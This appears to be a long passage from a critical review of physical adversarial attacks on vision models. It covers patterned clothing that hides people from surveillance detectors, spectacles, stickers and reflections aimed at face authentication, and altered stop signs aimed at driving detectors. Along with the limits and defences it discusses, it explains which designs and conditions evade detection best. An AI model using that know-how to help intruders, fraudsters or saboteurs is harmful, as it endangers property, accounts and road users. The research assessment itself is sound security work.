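Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DePatch*, filmed several of these patterns under the same conditions. They argue that earlier patterns are fragile because the attacker optimises every part at once, so damage to one part can spoil the whole. To make their own pattern, DePatch, they blanked out random blocks at each optimisation step, which forced the remaining blocks to work without them. Three people wore each pattern in front of a camera connected to YOLOv2, which gave 108 images per condition. The table shows the share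 of images in which the attack succeeded.

| Pattern | 1.5 m | 3 m | 4.5 m | Both hands in front | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues, poster | 12% | 59% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Xu and colleagues, poster | 22% | 67% | 17% | 8% | 8% |
| AdvTexture, poster | 56% | 81% | 17% | 29% | 36% |
| DePatch, poster | 70% | 90% | 83% | 81% | 57% |
| AdvTexture, clothing | 78% | 100% | 33% | 55% | 63% |
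| DePatch, clothing | 100% | 100% | 86% | 86% | 69% |

The comparison may be unfair to the older patterns. Cheng and colleagues were testing their own method against its rivals, and they copied Xu and colleagues' pattern from the published paper. They also copied Wu and colleagues' pattern from a published paper, for a test on stored photographs. YOLOv2's average precision was 57% with that pattern, and 77% once they varied the pattern's rotation, brightness, contrast and noise. They note that Wu and colleagues trained that pattern on a different image collection. Even so, the drop at 4.5 metres is large, and many security cameras are farther than that from the people they film.

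Bagley and colleagues tried to remove the differences between filmed trials. They replaced people with life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities and showed the patterns on a screen, at distances from 2 to 9 metres and fixed angles. The patterns' effect tended to fade with distance, but with large spikes that the researchers could not fully explain. The cut-outs were also harder to detect farther away even without a pattern, so some misses at long range would have happened anyway.

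They also tested whether patterns computed on YOLOv2 worked physically against other detectors, and wrote that the results were "not good enough to be reported". This matters because intruders will rarely know which model a site uses. On stored images, the same patterns had transferred fairly well to small versions of YOLOv5 and much less well to large ones.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, from April 2026, describes a patch that attacks confidence, box position and non-maximum suppression together. On stored images from two collections, the patch left the mAP of every detector tested below 45%, even when it was made using a different detector. The text and the table disagree about which axis shows the detector under attack, so the figures are a poor guide to how well a patch made for one detector works against another. The measured physical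 trials used a 24 cm patch at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, with 20 runs per setting. The paper calls 1.5 metres far range for surveillance, but an intruder that close could probably cover the camera by hand.

### Cameras mounted above the street

*AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests more realistic camera positions, using clothing designed for cameras that look down on pedestrians from poles and buildings. The pattern covers about 85% of the body. The optimisation uses rendered people in motion, eight consecutive frames at a time. To produce a long unbroken gap in detection rather than many separate misses, the loss adds a penalty when the detector finds the person again after a run of misses, and the penalty grows with the length of the run.

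The filmed trials used a Hikvision surveillance camera mounted at 3 metres indoors and 5 metres outdoors. Outdoors, the subjects were 5 to 30 metres away. In one set of 525 real images, YOLOv5 missed the wearer in 392, or 74.7% (the paper gives 74.8%). Its mean confidence that a person was present fell from 84.30% to 39.38%. The pattern was designed to fool this detector, the smallest version of YOLOv5.

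The effect of the patterned clothes varied widely with posture. With ordinary clothes, the detection rate was 100% in every posture. With the patterned clothes, it was 8.7% for a person standing, 15.8% for one running and 35.6% for one walking. Swinging arms and legs hide parts of the pattern and expose more of the body's outline. For a person sneaking, the posture closest to an intruder's, the rate was only 7.5%.

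Huang and colleagues report transfer between detectors separately from the filmed trials:

| Pattern designed for | Tested on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87.05% |
| YOLO models | Faster R-CNN | 3.81% to 29.90% |
| YOLO models | D-DETR, a transformer detector | 16.19% to 61.90% |
| D-DETR | YOLO models | 74.10% to 74.67% |

These results are for stored images, but it is unclear whether the images were rendered or photographed. The paper describes a related figure, 89.71% against YOLOv2, as coming from simulation. However, all the percentages match fractions of 525, the number of real images in the test above, rather than of the 3,696 rendered images the paper lists for its digital tests.

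The results give an intruder some reason to design a pattern on D-DETR, but the range for Faster R-CNN shows how poorly a pattern can work if the intruder guesses wrong. Newer detectors also varied in how well they handled a pattern designed for YOLOv2. YOLOv8n still found 64% of people, YOLOv10n found 67% and YOLOv12n, from 2025, found 92%.

### From missed frames to a missed intruder

An alarm system does not need to detect the intruder in every frame. If the 35.6% figure for walking is a share of frames, a camera recording 25 frames a second would detect the walker about nine times a second. An alarm triggered by any single detection would go off almost at once. An alarm that required ten detections in a row, to avoid false alarms, would almost never go off if the detections were scattered at random. The pattern's effectiveness at a given site could therefore depend on how many detections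 the alarm requires, a setting that is separate from the detector.

The length of the gaps in detection is thus more informative than the share of missed frames. In a simulated junction, with YOLOv2 as the detector, AdvSerial caused a median longest gap of about 11 frames and a maximum of about 29. At 25 frames a second, these gaps last about 0.4 and 1.2 seconds, too short for an intruder to cross a yard.

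Trackers can lengthen the gaps or bridge them. With DeepSORT, which depends on the detector's boxes, the longest gap grew from 10 frames to 74, or about three seconds. With QDTrack, which also compares appearance between frames, it stayed at 13. SiamRPN++ was barely affected because it searches for a stored image of the person instead of using the detector. But someone has to supply that image first, so SiamRPN++ cannot raise the initial alarm.

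The definition of success can also make evasion look easier than it is. Both Cheng and colleagues and Huang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the detector's box overlaps too little with the person. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their pattern sometimes produces "person" boxes in the wrong place, which would still set off an alarm that responds to any person in the yard. This problem matters less for AdvSerial, whose success rate against YOLOv2 stayed at 89.71% even when a box needed to overlap the person only slightly to count as a detection.

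In their filmed trials, Xu, Cheng, Bagley, Huang and their respective colleagues ran published detectors on recorded images. None of the four teams tested a commercial alarm system, though Huang and colleagues took their pictures with a commercial surveillance camera. The trials show that a printed pattern can hide a person from a known model in many frames, but they do not measure how often an intruder would get past an alarm system with its own model, threshold, zones and timing rules.

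### Overlapping cameras, thermal sensors and guards

Huang and colleagues recommend cameras with overlapping views, because a pattern that works from one direction may fail from another. When they filmed clothes designed to fool YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, the patterns worked from most directions, but their success rate fell close to zero in some views from behind. The simulation had shown at least 95% success for every rear view, so simulated angles are a poor substitute for filming.

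They also suggest tilting cameras down by more than 45 degrees, so that the head and shoulders hide more of the pattern. In their simulation, however, the attack worked almost perfectly up to 60 degrees, and its success rate fell to about 57% only when the camera was nearly overhead. A camera at that angle covers little ground, so a long fence would need many cameras.

Darkness can help an intruder even without a printed pattern, and a pattern adds to that advantage. The T-shirt and the garments did worse outdoors, but in Huang and colleagues' rendered scenes the detector missed the most people at night and in fog. On a clear night, it missed 31% of people in ordinary clothes and between 54% and 79% of those in patterned ones, compared with 6% and between 29% and 46% on a sunny day.

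A thermal camera forms its image from heat, so a pattern of printed colours should have little effect on it, though the trials above did not test this. Thermal detectors have other weaknesses, and Bagley and colleagues cite attacks designed for infrared and for cameras that combine several wavelengths. An intruder facing both thermal and visible-light cameras would need clothing that defeats both. Door contacts and fence vibration sensors do not depend on the intruder's appearance.

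A guard who looks at the screen only after an alarm offers no protection against a missed detection. Guards who patrol or watch live video may notice the intruder, since a person covered in a bright, unfamiliar pattern is likely to attract attention, but none of these trials measured how often they do.

Some researchers have tried to make the patterns look ordinary enough that a guard might overlook them. The 2022 survey describes several such designs, including one that uses models trained to generate realistic images. Huang and colleagues filmed a natural-looking pattern called NatPatch in the same postures as their own pattern, AdvSerial. In their test, NatPatch gave much less protection from the camera. The detector found its wearer 73% of the time when sneaking and 85% when walking, compared with 7.5% and 36% for AdvSerial.

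## Laboratory attacks on face authentication

To get into someone else's account, an attacker needs the face detector to work normally and the models that run after it to fail. Hiding a face from the detector does not achieve this, so experiments on face detectors are a poor guide to the risk of fraudulent logins. Most of the relevant evidence comes from attacks on other models.

### From a face to a decision

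Face authentication starts with an object detector whose only class is "face". *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense strategies* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) names MTCNN and RetinaFace as leading detectors for this step.

The software then aligns the face by locating points such as the eyes and nose, then rotating and scaling the picture to put these points in standard positions. Kilany and Mahfouz cite a test in which alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a recognition model, from 98.87% to 99.63%, removing about two-thirds of its errors.

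A liveness detector checks that a living person is in front of the camera. According to *Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026), such models typically check for unusual texture or noise in the image, or for signs of life such as blinking. Kilany and Mahfouz omit this check from their list of stages, which goes straight from the detector to the recogniser, and many laboratory attacks omit it too.

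Another network converts the aligned face into an embedding, a vector of numbers that should be similar for two pictures of the same person and different for two people. The system compares the new embedding, a, with the embedding b that it stored when the user enrolled. A common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result ranges from −1 to 1 and is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. For example, if each face were represented by only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) would have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings usually contain hundreds of numbers.

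The system accepts the user if the similarity exceeds a threshold. *AdvHat* (Komkov and Petiushko, 2019) gives a range of thresholds for ArcFace, a public recognition model. On one benchmark, the threshold was 0.328 for a false accept rate of 10% and 0.823 for a rate of 0.1%. A face with a similarity of 0.5 would pass at the first setting and fail at the second, so an attack's success rate means little without the threshold.

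Only the first step uses an object detector. The liveness detector is a classifier despite its name, and the embedding network returns numbers that describe a face, not boxes. The division is not quite exact, because MTCNN detects faces and also locates the points for alignment.

### Dodging, impersonation and the chance of entry

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues distinguish dodging from impersonation in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016). In a dodging attack, the attacker wants the system to mistake their face for anyone else's, while in an impersonation attack they want it to mistake their face for one particular person's. Kilany and Mahfouz call dodging "obfuscation". *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognisers, treats the attacker's aim as a separate part of the test, alongside the type of alteration, the attacker's knowledge and whether the attack works on one face or many.

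At a login, a dodging attack normally results in denied access, whether the detector misses the face or the recogniser fails to match it. In crowd surveillance, either error can help a wanted person avoid identification.

Dodging can also help a fraudster get a second identity document. Kilany and Mahfouz mention systems that stop people from obtaining several driving licences or passports under different names. An applicant could evade such a system if their new photograph didn't match their old one. Fooling the detector would help them little, because they would still have to supply a usable photograph of a face.

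Fraudulent entry to an account requires three things: the system has to detect a face, classify it as live and match it to the account holder. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker's face passes the detector 90% of the time, the liveness check 20% of the time and the match 30% of the time. If the stages are independent, the chance of entry is

0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054, or 5.4%

Out of 1,000 attempts, 900 would pass the detector, 180 of those would pass the liveness check, and 54 of those would match. The chance of entry would therefore be 5.4%, and quoting the 30% match rate instead would overstate it more than fivefold.

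The stages may well not be independent. Suppose half the attempts take place in good light, where the attacker passes the liveness check 35% of the time and the match 50% of the time, and half in poor light, where the rates are 5% and 10%. The averages are still 20% and 30%, but the chance of entry rises to 8.1% because the two successes tend to occur together. Success at one stage can also make success at the other less likely. For example, a heavier disguise might look more like the victim but less like living skin. If half the attempts had a 35% liveness rate and a 10% match rate, and the other half had rates of 5% and 50%, the chance of entry would be only 2.7%.

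If each attempt has a 5.4% chance of success, an attacker has about a 24% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Attempts that reuse the same flawed disguise are not independent, however, and may all fail. An operator can also lock the account after a few failures.

### Hiding a face from the detector

MTCNN runs three small networks in turn. The first scans the image at several sizes and proposes regions that may contain a face, and the other two refine the proposals. Kaziakhmedov, Kireev and colleagues (2019), in *Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system*, attacked only the first network. If that network does not propose the face, the other two cannot refine it.

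Kaziakhmedov and colleagues attacked a face detector whose internals they knew. They printed black-and-white patches, which people wore on a surgical mask or on their cheeks. They filmed the wearers close up, at medium range and far away, and averaged the share of missed faces over 1,000 frames for each setting of the detector. The detector missed the face much more often with either kind of patch. The researchers published the rates only as a graph and did not state how many people wore the patches. They also acknowledge that the patches did not transfer well to people whose pictures they had left out of the optimisation.

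The test included no liveness check or recogniser. Its result is a form of dodging, and is most relevant to surveillance.

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection*, looked for a single patch that would work on any face. They used WIDER FACE, a collection of 32,203 photographs containing 393,703 labelled faces. They digitally pasted the patch over part of each face, and its sides were about half as long as the face. The detector reported a face only if its confidence exceeded 0.99. The table shows the results for the photographs labelled easy in WIDER FACE.

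| What covers part of the face | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.0% | 73.4% |
| Random noise | 99.1% | 54.9% |
| Ordinary photographs of faces (three tested) | 51.8% to 98.4% | 30.2% to 39.5% |
| Patch from the first method, started from noise | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Patch designed to avoid false faces | 98.2% | 20.6% |
| The same patch at 60% of its size | 99.1% | 62.5% |

The first method hid nearly all the real faces from the detector, but its patches came to look like faces during the optimisation, and the detector reported them instead. In a login system, the next models would then receive a picture of the patch. Yang and colleagues also designed patches that the detector does not report, but with these it still found about a fifth of the real faces.

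Covering the face accounts for part of the effect, since random noise alone lowered recall by 18.5 points. Yang and colleagues write that pasting on an ordinary photograph of a face did not significantly lower recall, but recall fell by roughly half in their figures. The 0.99 threshold also favours the attack, as the 0.7 threshold did in Xu and colleagues' T-shirt trials.

The patches transferred to some extent. When Yang and colleagues computed them on SSD and RetinaNet, the main detector's recall fell to 29.9% and 28.7%. A patch computed on Faster R-CNN lowered it to 3.8%, but their version of Faster R-CNN used the main detector to propose regions. Because the attacker had already worked with a large part of the target, this result is weak evidence about detectors the attacker has never seen.

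They also explain that average precision can miss a successful attack because it depends on how the detector ranks its boxes. If a patch lowers every real face from 0.995 to 0.9 while the background stays at 0.1, the ranking and the average precision are unchanged, but a system with a threshold of 0.99 would report no faces.

Okano, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Remote Adversarial Patch Attacks on Face Detectors with Tiling and Scaling*, left the face untouched and filled the background with a repeating pattern. They aimed to protect privacy, for instance in online meetings. They used stored images from two collections, one with small faces from indoor recordings of 124 people and the other with mostly large frontal faces from press conferences. The table shows how many faces three detectors still found when the pattern came from the same collection as the test images.

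| Detector | Small faces found, of 3,000 | Large faces found, of 3,315 |
|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 513 (17%) | 3,132 (94%) |
| S3FD | 1,967 (66%) | 3,227 (97%) |
| RetinaFace | 1,947 (65%) | 3,147 (95%) |

The pattern may not fully explain the low figure for MTCNN. The reference list of faces came from S3FD, and Okano and colleagues do not report how many of the small faces MTCNN found without a pattern. MTCNN found almost the same number, 512, with a pattern computed on the other collection. They take such results as evidence that the patterns carry over between collections, but the figures would also fit a detector that often misses these small faces even without a pattern.

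The pattern had almost no effect on large, frontal faces, which is how a face usually appears when a user logs in by holding a phone or standing at a door. In principle, a saboteur could use a background pattern to lock out legitimate users without touching them, but these results give little reason to expect this to work. The tests did not include a recogniser or a liveness check.

### Printed spectacles and a sticker on a hat

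Attacks on the recogniser are closer to account fraud. Sharif and colleagues designed printed spectacle frames that make a recognition network misidentify the wearer. They wanted attacks that bystanders would not notice, and noted that liveness checks can largely stop cruder methods such as holding up a photograph or wearing a printed mask.

Three of the researchers wore the frames. They knew the networks' internals and tested the networks in isolation, without a liveness check. Dodging succeeded at least 80% of the time. Impersonation rates varied widely with the wearer and the target. One wearer passed as the actress Milla Jovovich 87.87% of the time and another passed as a man 88% of the time, but the third passed as the actor Clive Owen only 16.13% of the time. These figures show that the attack is possible, but three wearers are too few to establish a typical success rate.

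The task also differed from a login. For the experiments with real people, Sharif and colleagues trained one network to recognise 10 people and another to recognise 143. Each network assigns an image to the known person with the highest probability, and can optionally require that probability to reach a minimum. An authentication system compares the face with one enrolled person and can reject it even if it matches everyone else less well. A wearer whose face looks more like Jovovich's than like anyone else's in a group of ten might still not look similar enough to unlock her phone.

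Sharif and colleagues made the test harder in one respect by including the wearers among the people the networks were trained to recognise. To impersonate someone, a wearer therefore had to look more like the target than like themselves to the network. They also report impersonation on a commercial recogniser whose internals they did not know.

Komkov and Petiushko tested only dodging, using a printed sticker on a hat. They computed a separate sticker for each of ten people, aged 5 to 36, against the public ArcFace model. They photographed each person in the hat with and without the sticker, and compared both pictures with an ordinary photograph of the same person. The test did not include a liveness check.

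The sticker lowered the similarity by more than 0.5 for everyone except the two children under ten, whose similarity was lower to begin with. With the sticker, nine of the ten people had a similarity of 0.2 or less to their own photograph. The most lenient threshold in Komkov and Petiushko's range was 0.328, so a system using any threshold in that range would have refused those nine. Komkov and Petiushko gave no success rate because it would depend on the threshold.

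Komkov and Petiushko also compared the pictures with 1,000 other people in a public collection. The closest stranger was almost always a better match than the wearer's own photograph, although the stickers were not designed to achieve this. This would help someone on a watch list, whom an operator might mistake for somebody else or fail to identify. It does not amount to impersonation, because the wearer could not choose the stranger and the match might still fall below the threshold.

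They then photographed four of the ten people in 11 further conditions, eight with the head turned or tilted and three with different lighting. They report that one sticker works across conditions. A camera at a door would record similar variety, but this test covered even fewer people than the first.

Both studies used colour prints and ordinary cameras. In *Accessorize in the Dark*, Cohen and Sharif point out that many access-control systems instead use near-infrared images, which researchers had assumed to be more secure. Colours that differ clearly to the eye can look alike in infrared, so a print designed for one kind of camera may fail on the other. Because earlier attacks had targeted visible-light cameras, Cohen and Sharif designed theirs specifically for near-infrared recognition.

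### Altered images of faces

Much of the work that Kilany and Mahfouz survey alters the image file instead of the person. They compare eight attacks in a table and list only one, the spectacle frames, as physical. Six need full access to the model. Four aim only at dodging, three only at impersonation and one at both.

AdvFaces, which aims at both dodging recognition and impersonating someone else, trains a network to produce subtle changes around features such as the eyes and nose. It needs full access to a recogniser only during training, and a single photograph of the target is enough. Kilany and Mahfouz report a success rate of 97.22% for dodging. That figure does not apply directly to account fraud, where the attacker has to impersonate the account holder.

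Impersonation requires more from the attacker. Kilany and Mahfouz describe one method, A3GN, that needs at least five pictures of the target and access to those stored at enrolment, which an outsider would rarely have. Another method works without access to the model but needs a large number of queries. The operator of a login system could easily limit these queries, since each one is a failed login attempt.

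Kilany and Mahfouz describe recent attacks that transfer better between recognisers, including one that uses many versions of a surrogate model saved during training. They also describe ProjAttacker, which projects changing patterns onto a face and reportedly gets past liveness detection, but they do not give its success rates or say how many people took part. A combined result for liveness and matching would be much more informative than the dodging rates reported in most of this literature.

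### A reflected face

In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka tested face matching and liveness detection against the same kind of attack. They adapted Pepper's ghost, a 19th-century stage illusion, to superimpose a reflection of one person's face on another's before the light reaches the camera. The attacker needs no access to the recogniser and computes no pattern, so the attack is not an adversarial example in the usual sense and is closer to holding up a photograph.

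The test used pictures of 100 people displayed on a laptop screen instead of live people in front of the camera. The researchers used five public recognition models to compare 8,482 frames from their recordings with the stored faces. They set two thresholds, at false match rates of 5% and 1%. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that a model wrongly accepts.

The table separates frames that matched the reflected person, the target of the impersonation, from frames that matched someone who was in neither picture.

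| Model | Target, at 5% | Someone else, at 5% | Target, at 1% | Someone else, at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.47% | 0.08% | 0.00% | 0.04% |
| AdaFace | 8.35% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 0.00% |
| buffalo_l | 9.30% | 0.00% | 7.26% | 0.00% |
| VGG-Face | 6.07% | 20.35% | 2.84% | 0.38% |
| ArcFace | 6.73% | 25.34% | 0.00% | 13.46% |

The conclusion of *Ghost Attack* reports an impersonation rate of up to 32.75%, which is ArcFace's total at the 5% threshold. Most of those matches were with someone other than the target. Such a match might open an office door that admits any employee, but it wouldn't unlock a chosen victim's account. At the 1% threshold, ArcFace never matched the target.

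The lenient thresholds help explain the wrong matches. If each comparison had an independent 5% chance of a false match, a stranger's face compared with 98 people would match at least one of them more than 99% of the time. Real systems can be far stricter. Kilany and Mahfouz cite results for FaceNet at a false accept rate of 0.001%, a thousandth of the rate in the stricter setting here.

The average match rate may understate the attack at full strength, because the recordings include frames with a faint reflection or none. Fitzsimmons and Czajka also count a recording as a breach if a model accepts even one frame. By that measure, ArcFace failed on 81 of the 100 recordings at the 1% threshold, and buffalo_l failed on 27. This makes the attack look stronger, but it describes a system that allows dozens of attempts, since a recording yields about 85 frames.

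They report success rates of 35% to 45% for dodging, but their definition of success is unclear. One sentence bases the rate on how often a frame's nearest match is correct, which would normally mean that the dodging had failed. The share of frames in which the model still accepted the original person as themselves is a more direct measure. At the 1% threshold, this share ranged from 26% for MagFace to 57% for AdaFace. MagFace also rejected about 15% of genuine pictures without any attack, so the attack only partly explains its low figure.

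Three liveness detectors, tested separately from the recognisers, passed 96%, 88% and 80% of frames as live when the reflection was at least 70% of full strength. The same detectors passed 94%, 95% and 90% of frames with no reflection, so the pass rate was slightly higher with the reflection for the first detector and lower for the other two.

All of those frames showed a photograph on a laptop screen, which a liveness detector should reject, but *Ghost Attack* treats them as stand-ins for living faces. The detectors had already missed the screen before the reflection was added, and two of them rated the picture as more suspicious with the reflection. Fitzsimmons and Czajka argue that living subjects would not have changed their main conclusions, but a liveness model could respond quite differently to a reflection over real skin than to one over a screen. They also did not test hardware that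 measures depth with structured light.

*Ghost Attack* states that its method defeats matching and liveness detection simultaneously, but it gives no rate for frames that passed both. Multiplying buffalo_l's 7.26% by the 80% pass rate of the strictest liveness detector gives an estimate of 5.8%. The true rate could be lower, because stronger reflections, which should improve the match with the target, also made that detector reject more frames.

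## Driving experiments, from missed signs to vehicle behaviour

A car can stop at a stop sign that its detector has missed in most frames, because the camera records the sign many times as the car approaches. Several other programs also process the detector's output before the car brakes.

### From camera to motion

A tracker links the detector's boxes from successive frames into persistent objects. In many cars, a fusion step compares these objects with data from radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Prediction software estimates where other road users will go, the planner chooses a path and a speed, and the controller turns the plan into braking, acceleration and steering. The car's movement changes the camera's view, so the process forms a closed loop.

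Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, found that earlier studies of printed attacks had counted the frames in which the detector missed an object, but had not tested whether a car would then break a traffic rule or hit something.

The tracker is often the first difficulty for an attacker. It starts following an object after a set number of consecutive detections and drops it after a set number of consecutive misses. Wang and colleagues list settings of 4 detections and 6 misses for Apollo, 3 and 5 for Autoware.AI (another open driving platform), and 4 and 40 for a tracker from a research paper. At 20 frames a second, 40 misses take two seconds, during which a car at 35 mph travels about 31 metres.

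If the detector finds a sign in 90% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance of four detections in a row is about 66%. A tracker with Apollo's settings will therefore almost certainly pick up the sign within a second and rarely lose it afterwards. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that tracking makes attacks harder but that carefully designed attacks still succeed.

The attack also has to work at the right distance. A car travelling at speed v that slows at a constant rate a needs a braking distance of

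d = v² / (2a)

Wang and colleagues use two rates, 3.4 m/s² for ordinary safe braking and 6.0 m/s² for the hardest braking. The formula gives these distances, without any delay before the brakes act:

| Speed | Braking at 3.4 m/s² | Braking at 6.0 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 18 m | 10 m |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 26 m | 15 m |
| 35 mph (56 km/h) | 36 m | 20 m |

To make the car run a stop sign, the attacker has to hide the sign until the car is too close to stop at the line. If the detector finds the sign earlier, the car starts braking in time.

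### The stop-sign dispute of 2017 and 2018

Lu and colleagues claimed early on that changing distances would defeat these attacks, based on a small set of tests with YOLO. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, roughly like seeing a full-sized sign from a few metres away. At 0.5 metres, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those with the most effective pattern. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% and 27% respectively, so the pattern had almost no effect.

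Lu and colleagues also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely misread the altered signs. In one run it labelled the sign as a sports ball, but only in two frames. They argued that a car could ignore such errors by taking a majority vote over recent frames.

These tests were too limited to settle the question. YOLO missed nearly three-quarters of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so a pattern could cause few additional misses. The camera in the car recorded only two frames a second. Each pattern was also designed for a single image, without expectation over transformation, the method that makes a printed pattern work across many views.

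In October 2017, the same group tested stop signs that another team had designed to fool an image classifier. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports that the signs did not fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN. The other team had cropped each image to the sign before classifying it, whereas a detector has to find the sign in the whole scene.

Two months later, the group presented signs that did fool detectors, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They optimised each pattern over frames from 12 videos of approaches to stop signs, then stuck the printed pattern on a real sign and filmed it from a passing car. Their two milder patterns worked well on stored video but only occasionally in print. With the most extreme pattern, Faster R-CNN found the sign in 78 of 209 frames (37%), compared with 151 of 205 (74%)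 for an ordinary sign nearby. The ordinary sign was smaller and so probably harder to detect, which suggests the pattern's real effect was larger than this comparison shows. But at close range against the sky, the detector found the patterned sign in 48 of 51 frames.

Other teams soon reported stronger results. The table includes the road tests that Zhao and colleagues published in 2019.

| Printed sign | Test | Frames in which the detector did not report a stop sign |
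|---|---|---|
| Lu, Sibai and Fabry, most extreme pattern | Filmed from a passing car | 63% |
| *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, stickers | Filmed outdoors from 9 m inwards | 63.5% |
| *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, full poster | Filmed outdoors from 9 m inwards | 72.5% |
| *ShapeShifter*, three posters | Driven towards from about 60 m at 5 to 15 mph | 99.8% to 100% |
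| Zhao and colleagues, patches on the sign | Driven past from 25 m at 30 km/h | 60% at a crossroads, 72% on a straight road |

In response to the majority-vote argument, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* accepts that a real system would rely on the majority of its predictions, but points out that the detector missed the sign in most frames. However, filming began only 9 metres from the sign, which is less than the braking distance at 25 mph even with the hardest braking. The experiment therefore leaves out the stretch of road where the car would have had to start braking.

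*ShapeShifter* covered that stretch, and the detector found an ordinary sign beside the altered one in every frame. But the attack could change everything on the sign except the white letters, and it was designed for one version of Faster R-CNN. The team also ran 15 indoor photographs of each altered sign through seven other detectors. Six of those detectors found a stop sign in all 15 photographs of one of the three patterns. The other two patterns transferred better to some models, but still failed on most.

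One of these signs was designed to make the detector report a person, which it did in 190 of 405 frames. The attack succeeded by the experiment's definition, but it might have made the car more cautious, since a planner might well slow down for a person at the roadside.

### Longer distances and ordinary roads

Zhao and colleagues tested distances at which a car would still have room to stop. Their patches covered 20% to 25% of the sign and hid it from YOLOv3 with an average success rate of 89% at 20 to 25 metres and 70% at 10 to 15 metres. The higher rate at longer range helps the attacker, because a fast car has to start braking while the sign is still distant.

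With the sign on a pole, the patches hid it from YOLOv3 in 92.4% of frames indoors but 53% outdoors. Removing the pole raised the outdoor rate to 76.6%. Zhao and colleagues think that detectors learn where signs usually appear as well as what they look like. If so, laboratory experiments with a loose sign overstate the danger on a road, where the pole and the street help the detector recognise it.

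How well the patches worked on other detectors depended on the model used to design them. Outdoors, patches designed on Faster R-CNN hid the sign from other detectors in 58% to 78% of frames. Those designed on YOLOv3 mostly had success rates below 20%.

In the road tests in the table, a person drove the car while a passenger filmed the sign with a phone. The researchers ran the detector on the recordings afterwards, so its errors could not affect the car. The tests show that the patches still work despite movement and changing angles at 30 km/h, but not what a self-driving car would have done.

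### The same signs in front of a simulated car

Wang and colleagues tested three existing attacks on a simulated car. They reproduced the stickers from *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, used sign images supplied by Zhao and colleagues, and reproduced FTE, an attack that another team published in 2022. They printed the signs at full size, placed them at the roadside and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They then calculated how often each detector found the sign, using at least 400 frames for each range of distances.

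They then used these detection rates in a driving simulator. In each frame, the program took the sign's true position and kept or dropped the detection according to the rate measured at that distance. The result went to a tracker, a planner from Apollo, and then controllers, including one used in the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. The car made ten runs at each speed, and a run counted as a violation if the car passed the stop line.

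| Attack | Detector | Average rate of missed detections | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers from *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* | YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | YOLOv3 | 53.1% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

The averages include distances that hardly affect whether the car stops in time. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. YOLOv3 still detected Zhao and colleagues' sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, so the system was already tracking the sign before the car had to brake.

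For YOLOv2, the average miss rate is a poor measure even of the stickers' effect on the detector, because it never found an ordinary sign beyond 20 metres. Averaged over the same distances, YOLOv2 missed the ordinary sign 66% of the time, only about five percentage points less than the sign with stickers. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the sign with stickers slightly more often than the ordinary one.

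The low figure for Faster R-CNN may understate the attack's effectiveness. Wang and colleagues used a different trained version of the detector from the one the sign was designed for, and they acknowledge that poor transfer between the two may explain the result.

They state in their abstract that none of the earlier attacks affected the car, but a later experiment in the same paper contradicts this. They tested the original FTE sign with YOLOv5 at 35 mph, varying the tracker and the braking rate. The car never passed the line with the hardest braking. With ordinary braking, it passed the line in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. The average over all six combinations was 18%.

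The braking distances explain the difference. With ordinary braking at 35 mph, the detector has to find the sign from about 36 metres away for the car to stop in time, but it missed the FTE sign in every frame beyond 35 metres. With the hardest braking, detection at 20 metres is early enough, and by then the detector usually finds the sign. A planner that normally brakes gently but brakes hard when a sign is detected late would avoid some of these violations. The experiment does not show how often the car would have passed an ordinary sign under the same settings.

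### What the simulator assumes

The simulator drops detections at random, one frame at a time, so the misses are scattered. On a road, a pattern that defeats the detector from one angle may do so for many consecutive frames, and consecutive misses are more likely to make the tracker drop the sign. The simulation may therefore understate the risk from the older signs.

Other assumptions probably make the attacks look more effective. The simulated system has no second sensor to check the camera and lacks the memory of signs found in some production cars. But a second sensor would help less with a sign than with a person. As Zhao and colleagues note, lidar and radar can detect an object but cannot identify it as a stop sign or determine that a traffic light is red.

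The car also drives at a constant speed until it detects the sign, and both the filming and the simulated driving were done in sunny weather. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which results from this simulator closely matched physical tests. They still say the effect on real self-driving cars is unclear, and leave tests on commercial systems such as Tesla's to future work.

Ten runs per speed is a small sample. If the true violation rate at one speed were 20%, ten runs would still have an 11% chance of producing no violations. Finding no violations across several attacks and speeds is stronger evidence than finding none in a single set of ten runs, but it does not rule out occasional violations.

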